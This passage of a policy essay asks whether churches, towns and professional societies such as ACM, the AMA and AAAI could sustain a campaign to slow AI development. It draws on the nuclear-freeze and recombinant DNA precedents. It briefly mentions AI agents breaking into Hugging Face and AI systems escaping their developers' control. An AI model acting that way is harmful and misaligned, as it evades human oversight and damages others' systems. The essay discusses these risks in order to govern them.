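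A parish priest or a neighbor might be more persuasive than the pope, because people know them and can argue with them. Organizers could test this cheaply by recruiting 60 willing congregations and picking 30 at random to hold a discussion led by a member. The other 30 would get the same material by mail. Organizers would then compare how many people in each group contacted Congress over the next three months. Most people who sympathized with the 1983 Dutch demonstration never intended to go, which suggests measuring action as well as opinion.

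### China, wealthy donors and the charge of a hoax

Opponents of the freeze said it served Moscow, and opponents of AI restraint say it would help China. Trump has called efforts to limit the technology part of a conspiracy by his political opponents. Opponents of restraint can also quote Xi, who called in Shenzhen for the United States and China to keep AI "always" under human control. Brezhnev had similarly praised a mutual freeze. A foreign leader's approval doesn't show who thought of a proposal, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work for American companies that compete with Chinese ones.

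Reagan said a freeze would lock in Soviet superiority, but Trump says the United States is ahead of China in AI. A mutual halt now would preserve an American lead, so Beijing has the better reason to complain. The serious objection is that if American companies stopped and Chinese companies secretly continued, the lead would disappear, perhaps before anyone noticed. Advocates can answer this only with a limit that binds both countries and can be verified, and neither appeal includes a way to verify one.

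The charge about money has some basis. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win regulations that would hurt smaller firms. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The freeze campaign also relied on a few rich donors at first, though they gave far less. A danger can be real even if rich people fund the warnings about it, but voters who can't judge the technical claims may reasonably ask who is paying for them. Groups that publish their donors' names will find that question easier to answer.

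Churches and towns are valuable hosts partly because they have their own money and their own reasons for acting, but they can lose that advantage. Pope Leo presented his encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and a critic could use their joint appearance to suggest that the church had taken one company's side. In 1983 the American bishops protected themselves from such criticism by hearing from all sides and writing their own text. A church committee on AI could do the same by questioning developers, skeptics and former employees of AI companies.

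### What each host would need

The American Catholic bishops would first have to decide, by a vote of the whole conference, whether they agree with the pope about slowing AI development. They could present their position as a prudential judgment, as they did in 1983 with the proposed nuclear weapons halt, so that Catholics who disagreed would not feel excluded. Parishes would then need what they lacked in the 1980s, such as a trained speaker in each diocese, a date for the first discussion and someone assigned to follow up.

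Presbyterians are closer to having a program than the table might suggest. Any presbytery can send an overture to the General Assembly, and congregations already keep part of the Peace & Global Witness Offering for local work. A session could probably spend some of that money on a speaker about AI in military decisions without waiting for a national policy. Without a similar source of money, other mainline churches are likely to stop at a resolution.

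Evangelical churches would need a way to discuss the subject without splitting. A national body like the Southern Baptist Convention can't commit its congregations to a position, and many members support the president. The Moore and Rodriguez letter is useful because it welcomes AI in medicine, so a pastor can start with what the congregation wants from the technology. Papal documents would be of limited use to synagogues and mosques, which would need material by their own scholars, as Jewish groups had in 1983 with Waskow's work on the story of Noah.

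A town can take up AI restraint more easily than it can sustain it. In 1982, ten voters could put an advisory article on a New Hampshire town's warrant, but they had a text from the freeze organizers to copy. An AI campaign would need its own text, which could ask Congress to seek a mutual, verified limit with China and, in the meantime, to make companies report serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need such reporting rules at home before an incident channel between them could work, so Congress could act on this request without waiting for Beijing. To do more than endorse the text, the town council would have to give someone a continuing duty, such as publishing an annual report on the data centers in its area and any incidents their operators have disclosed.

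## Professional and scientific societies as hosts for AI restraint

A town or church that takes up AI restraint has to bring in technical knowledge from outside. Computing and engineering societies already have members with that knowledge, including some of the people building the most capable systems. But many members earn their living from AI, and the societies exist partly to promote the field. Doctors depend less on the AI industry, although most of them now use its products.

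### The powers of a society

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international computing society, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members who can't reliably predict a system's future risks must keep reassessing them or not deploy the system. The code therefore already restrains the release of systems, though not their development. ACM can discipline members who break the code, but an engineer doesn't have to belong to ACM to work at an AI company, so losing her membership would do her little harm.

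Losing a license is a more serious penalty. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. A state board can stop a licensed engineer from approving bridges, but it could do the same to an AI developer only if a legislature first required a license for the work.

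Societies also help write technical standards, which companies often follow because customers, insurers or regulators expect them to. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a new American project on the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, such as their use in cyberattacks or biological attacks. The project's committee works by consensus, so companies that send members can influence how strict the standard is.

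Conference organizers decide which papers to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, began requiring authors to discuss the possible social consequences of their work. Under a stricter rule, conferences could reject papers on methods that reviewers judged too dangerous to spread, but this would have little effect on a company that keeps its best methods secret.

The easiest step for a society is to state a position and defend it before Congress. It could already testify on the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, which would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules and would ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

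### Adopting a position

IEEE is the largest society for electrical and electronics engineers, and its American arm, IEEE-USA, lobbies in Washington. A committee of members with AI expertise publishes position statements that staff use with Congress and federal agencies. IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees* says that the board adopts these positions and that they reflect a consensus of American members. A consensus rule favors wording that no large group will object to. IEEE-USA's *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asked for ethical design and protection of human rights "while simultaneously encouraging innovation and effectiveness."

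The American Medical Association (AMA) works more like the Presbyterian Church. State and specialty societies send delegates and resolutions to its House of Delegates, which debates the resolutions and votes on them. A doctor who wanted the AMA to support an AI slowdown could start with her state medical society, as a Presbyterian could start with her presbytery.

The main difficulty with AI's own professional societies is their members. Those who work for AI companies may fear for their jobs or share prices, or may not be free to speak. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of three AI companies complained in a letter quoted by The Hill that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. AI companies also sponsor the field's conferences and recruit at them.

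The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has an additional problem, because the first goal it lists is promoting research in AI and its responsible use. Supporters of a slowdown could appeal to its mission statement, which calls for "safe and responsible AI", but they would still be asking a research society to vote for less research, and its members may not want to. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, that AAAI published in early 2025, about 70 percent opposed halting research toward human-level AI until there was a way to control it fully. About three-quarters also doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce such AI, so many may have thought a halt unnecessary.

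AAAI can still give the subject a platform. Its January 2026 conference had a special track on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and the track had its own volume in the proceedings (AAAI, 2026). Such a track is useful to people who want safer systems, and it doesn't require the society to say how fast anyone should build them.

### Advice on using AI

Most of the medical societies' recent work concerns AI in the clinic. At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA's House of Delegates opposed letting AI replace physicians in deciding what insurers will cover, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. In October the AMA published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks, but it is not binding, as Kallur notes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject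 AI Advice* reports that the delegates voted in November to seek legal protection for doctors who reject an AI tool's recommendation.

These policies may well protect patients, but they would not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from training a more capable general-purpose model. IEEE ProComm's *Professional Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Professional Communication* (2025) would not stop them either.

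The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose members study how people work with machines, has been bolder. Its statement *The AI Danger In the Making* criticizes the US government for punishing Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its AI without constraints. A society that will criticize the Pentagon in public could presumably criticize an AI company too, but this statement is also about how AI is used.

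| Society | Subject | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | Members' conduct | Could keep a member from deploying a risky system |
| National Society of Professional Engineers | Who may build safety-critical AI | Could exclude some people from the work |
| IEEE-USA | Regulation | Would govern it while encouraging it |
| AAAI | Research and responsible use | Promotes it |
| AMA | Oversight, evidence and liability in medicine | Little, outside medical products |
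| Human Factors and Ergonomics Society | Military use | None directly |

None of these is an endorsement of AI restraint, the first of the four levels of support. People can also shift from arguing for restraint to arguing about how AI is used without noticing. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) opens with a call for Washington to listen to the AI executives who want a slowdown, but most of its recommendations are for rules on AI in health care.

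### Do doctors have a duty to prevent an AI disaster?

A few doctors have tried to repeat the nuclear argument. A 2023 article in BMJ Global Health, written partly by members of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, compared AI to the nuclear threat of the 1980s, according to Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023). The article called for a moratorium on self-improving AI, and Common Dreams quotes its warning that the time to avoid serious harm was running out. Two years later, the British family doctor Richard Armitage wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* (2025) that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threat from human-level AI.

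In September 2026 Armitage and two others started Physicians for AI Safety, an issue-based professional group. Deaton (2026), in *Physicians For AI Safety*, reprints a letter in which Armitage invites a doctor to sign the group's one-sentence statement that preventing severe harm from AI should be a global priority "alongside pandemics and nuclear war." Ira Helfand, a longtime leader of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), has signed. Armitage says the statement is short so that doctors can sign it without accepting any particular forecast or policy. That should bring in more signatures, but a member of Congress could agree with the statement and still vote against any limit on AI.

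Deaton also writes that six prominent physician organizations made the statement with the group. He may be confusing it with the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The College, the AMA and four other societies had issued that statement, which concerned AI in health care, three days earlier. If so, his mistake shows how easily a list of supporters can come to include organizations that never discussed the question.

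Whether PSR's argument, that doctors must help prevent what they can't treat, works for AI depends on the kind of harm:

- **An engineered pandemic.** If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the sick could overwhelm hospitals much as a bomb's victims would. But doctors have vaccines, drugs and quarantine for some diseases, and their duty to prevent an outbreak might lead them to ask for tighter control of laboratories instead of AI.
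- **Attacks on hospitals.** Criminals already do this without much help from AI. The 2024 attack on the billing firm Change Healthcare affected about 193 million people, according to The Progressive. Doctors know this harm well, but hospitals usually recover from it.
- **Permanent loss of control over a superintelligent system.** Here there might really be no remedy. But that is a judgment about machines, and medical training doesn't help anyone make it.

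The medical argument is therefore weakest for the danger that most worries supporters of restraint. Pandemics are the best subject for doctors, provided they can show that limiting AI would prevent harm that laboratory controls would not.

They would also struggle to match PSR's calculations. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet examined 17 threats and found that only two, nuclear war and malicious, uncontrolled AI, could cause human extinction. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość* reports the commission's estimate that preventing the AI threat would save 10.4 billion years of healthy life, less than half the figure for obesity. The commission stressed that its AI estimates were uncertain.

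A rough calculation shows how much this kind of estimate depends on the assumed odds of disaster, unlike the count of hospital beds in Detroit, which didn't depend on the odds of a war. If all 8.3 billion people alive today died and lost 40 healthy years each, the total would be about 330 billion years. A 3 percent chance of that would produce the commission's figure, though the commission may have reached it another way. Someone who thinks the chance is 30 percent would get a figure ten times as large.

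Some doctors think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone. Prasad, in *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all*, argues that a virus able to kill everyone would have to stay deadly as it spread, although natural selection often favors milder strains. He doesn't claim to know whether the chance is 10 percent or a tiny fraction of 1 percent.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is also a tool that many doctors use and value. The American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 81 percent of physicians used AI at work, up from 38 percent in 2023, and that more than three-quarters thought it helped them care for patients. A doctor can value a program that writes up her notes and still oppose superintelligence. Armitage makes this distinction in his letter, and an organizer at a medical meeting would need to make it at the start.

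### How much do AI researchers agree?

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. Only about 15 percent of those invited replied, and people who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer.

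Both this survey and AAAI's came before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so opinion may have changed, but researchers still disagree. That September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls extinction the most likely outcome. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that such claims can't be tested, and Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an AI system would probably fail to make a working super-virus.

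Doctors could agree more easily about blast and burns because they didn't have to estimate the chance of a war. But AI researchers also disagree about what would happen if a company built a system more capable than people. A survey that told respondents to assume such a system existed, and asked only what would happen then, would better indicate whether the field could ever speak from a consensus as the doctors did.

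Mathematicians have agreed on a more limited claim. On September 16, 2026, after an OpenAI model was credited with solving the Navier-Stokes problem, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to its president. They judged that AI models now work at the level of top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*. They asked the Society to tell the government and the media that this was an emergency. Almost 200 researchers have now signed the letter.

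The signers are well qualified to judge a proof. They also argued that the same systems are probably as strong in cybersecurity and biological weapons, but those subjects are outside their field, and Prasad doubts that progress in mathematics carries over to biology. Their letter is still good evidence that capabilities have risen quickly in at least one demanding subject, and a fellow can sign it without believing any forecast of extinction.

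### The employees' letter

The 1,134 people on an early list of "Pacing the Frontier" signers may know more about the newest AI systems than most members of any professional or scientific society. The list, which akrolsmir (2026) copied on July 28 in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Slightly later figures in El Patagónico's *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo* are higher for all four companies, but nobody from SpaceXAI had signed.

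The employees could sign the letter without defying their employers. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future." A critic could reasonably say the letter simply expressed company policy. Still, 267 people, or 24 percent, signed anonymously. Some may have wanted privacy, but others evidently saw a risk in signing even a letter that their leaders supported.

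The letter is a weaker professional action than the university scientists' pledge to refuse missile-defense money, because the AI employees promised nothing about their own work. In a comparable pledge, they might refuse to help automate AI research until an outside body had approved the safeguards. Far fewer people would sign that, but a company would have to take it more seriously.

A letter also leaves no organization behind. In an earlier letter about military AI, Google and OpenAI employees wrote that the government's pressure worked only while staff at each company didn't know where the others stood, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A society could keep them in touch permanently and keep them as members after they leave their jobs. Jacob Coxon signed in July as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September to warn the public. He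 could no longer sign as an employee, but he could have remained a member of ACM.

More than 200 economists, researchers and technology leaders also acted as individuals, signing a July statement that called for guardrails and new institutions to steer AI toward complementing human workers, as Los Angeles Times' *Economists, tech leaders warn AI could bring 'large-scale job displacement'* (2026) reports. Lawyers have been more cautious. The American Bar Association's AI institute scheduled a panel on superintelligence for October, and its chair changed the contents after Coxon resigned, according to The Legal 500's *American Bar Association AI & Robotics National Institute* (2026). A panel gives lawyers continuing-education credit but doesn't commit the association to a view.

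### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have halted their own research before. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. At a 1973 conference some of them worried that the bacteria might spread disease, and they wrote to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off one of his own experiments, to lead a committee.

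In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared outbreaks did not occur.

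The biologists' halt is the strongest precedent for AI restraint because they stopped before anyone had been hurt, over a danger they could only imagine. The people who proposed it stood to gain from the experiments. They also began with a letter to an academy, as the Royal Society's fellows have.

The comparison between biology and AI fails in several ways. Most of the biologists relied on government grants, so the agency that paid them could enforce the rules. The leading AI companies have private money and don't need a journal to accept their work. Commercial pressure also came late to biology. Genentech, the field's first big company, was founded in April 1976, more than a year after the Asilomar conference, while AI companies already compete for enormous revenues.

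The biologists could also name the experiments they were stopping and knew roughly how to make them safer, for example by using weakened bacteria. AI researchers have no equivalent of those bacteria, and they would have to put off training a general-purpose system whose dangerous abilities they might discover only afterward. The biologists' seven-month pause was easy to accept partly because everyone expected it to end.

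Asilomar left out the public as well. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at its universities, and a citizens' panel reviewed the precautions before the city let them proceed. A scientific society that decides how to restrain AI without consulting the public should expect similar resistance.

AAAI commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects in 2008 and deliberately held its main meeting at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 recombinant DNA conference. The panel was mostly skeptical of radical predictions and asked for more research on verifying how complex systems behave, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI safety*. In May 2026, another gathering brought together leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. Berg's committee had the backing of the National Academy of Sciences, but *Singapore Consensus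 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that contributors spoke as individuals and not for their organizations.

### What would make a society a workable host

A national academy is probably the best place to start. It advises the government, elects its members for life and doesn't depend on selling conference booths to AI companies. Academies do have some ties to the industry, since Elon Musk is still a fellow of the Royal Society. But an academy could commission a study of AI like the American Physical Society's report on missile defense.

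The panel would need a question that experts can answer, such as whether existing tests would reveal that a system could escape its developers' control, or whether inspectors could verify a limit on training by tracking AI chips. "Will AI kill everyone?" would split any panel. The panel would also need access to unreleased models, which the companies would have to grant or Congress would have to require. Company employees could give evidence but shouldn't vote on the conclusions, and every panel member should disclose shares and consulting fees. The physicists took 18 months. An AI panel that took as long would have to publish interim findings, or its report might describe systems that nobody uses anymore.

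ACM could act on a smaller scale by explaining how its rule on unpredictable systems applies to the most advanced models. Members who work at AI companies could then cite their profession's rule when objecting to a release. The AMA could ask which AI capabilities would make a pandemic harder to stop, and support limits on them.

If a society adopted a text limiting AI development by recorded vote, then assigned a budget and a staff member to work on it, that would be better evidence that it had become a host for AI restraint than another statement in favor of responsible AI. The evidence would be stronger if the society kept its position after a sponsor withdrew, or paid for a lawyer when an employer punished a member for following the code. A year later, the society could ask a random sample of members whether they knew of the position and had acted on it.
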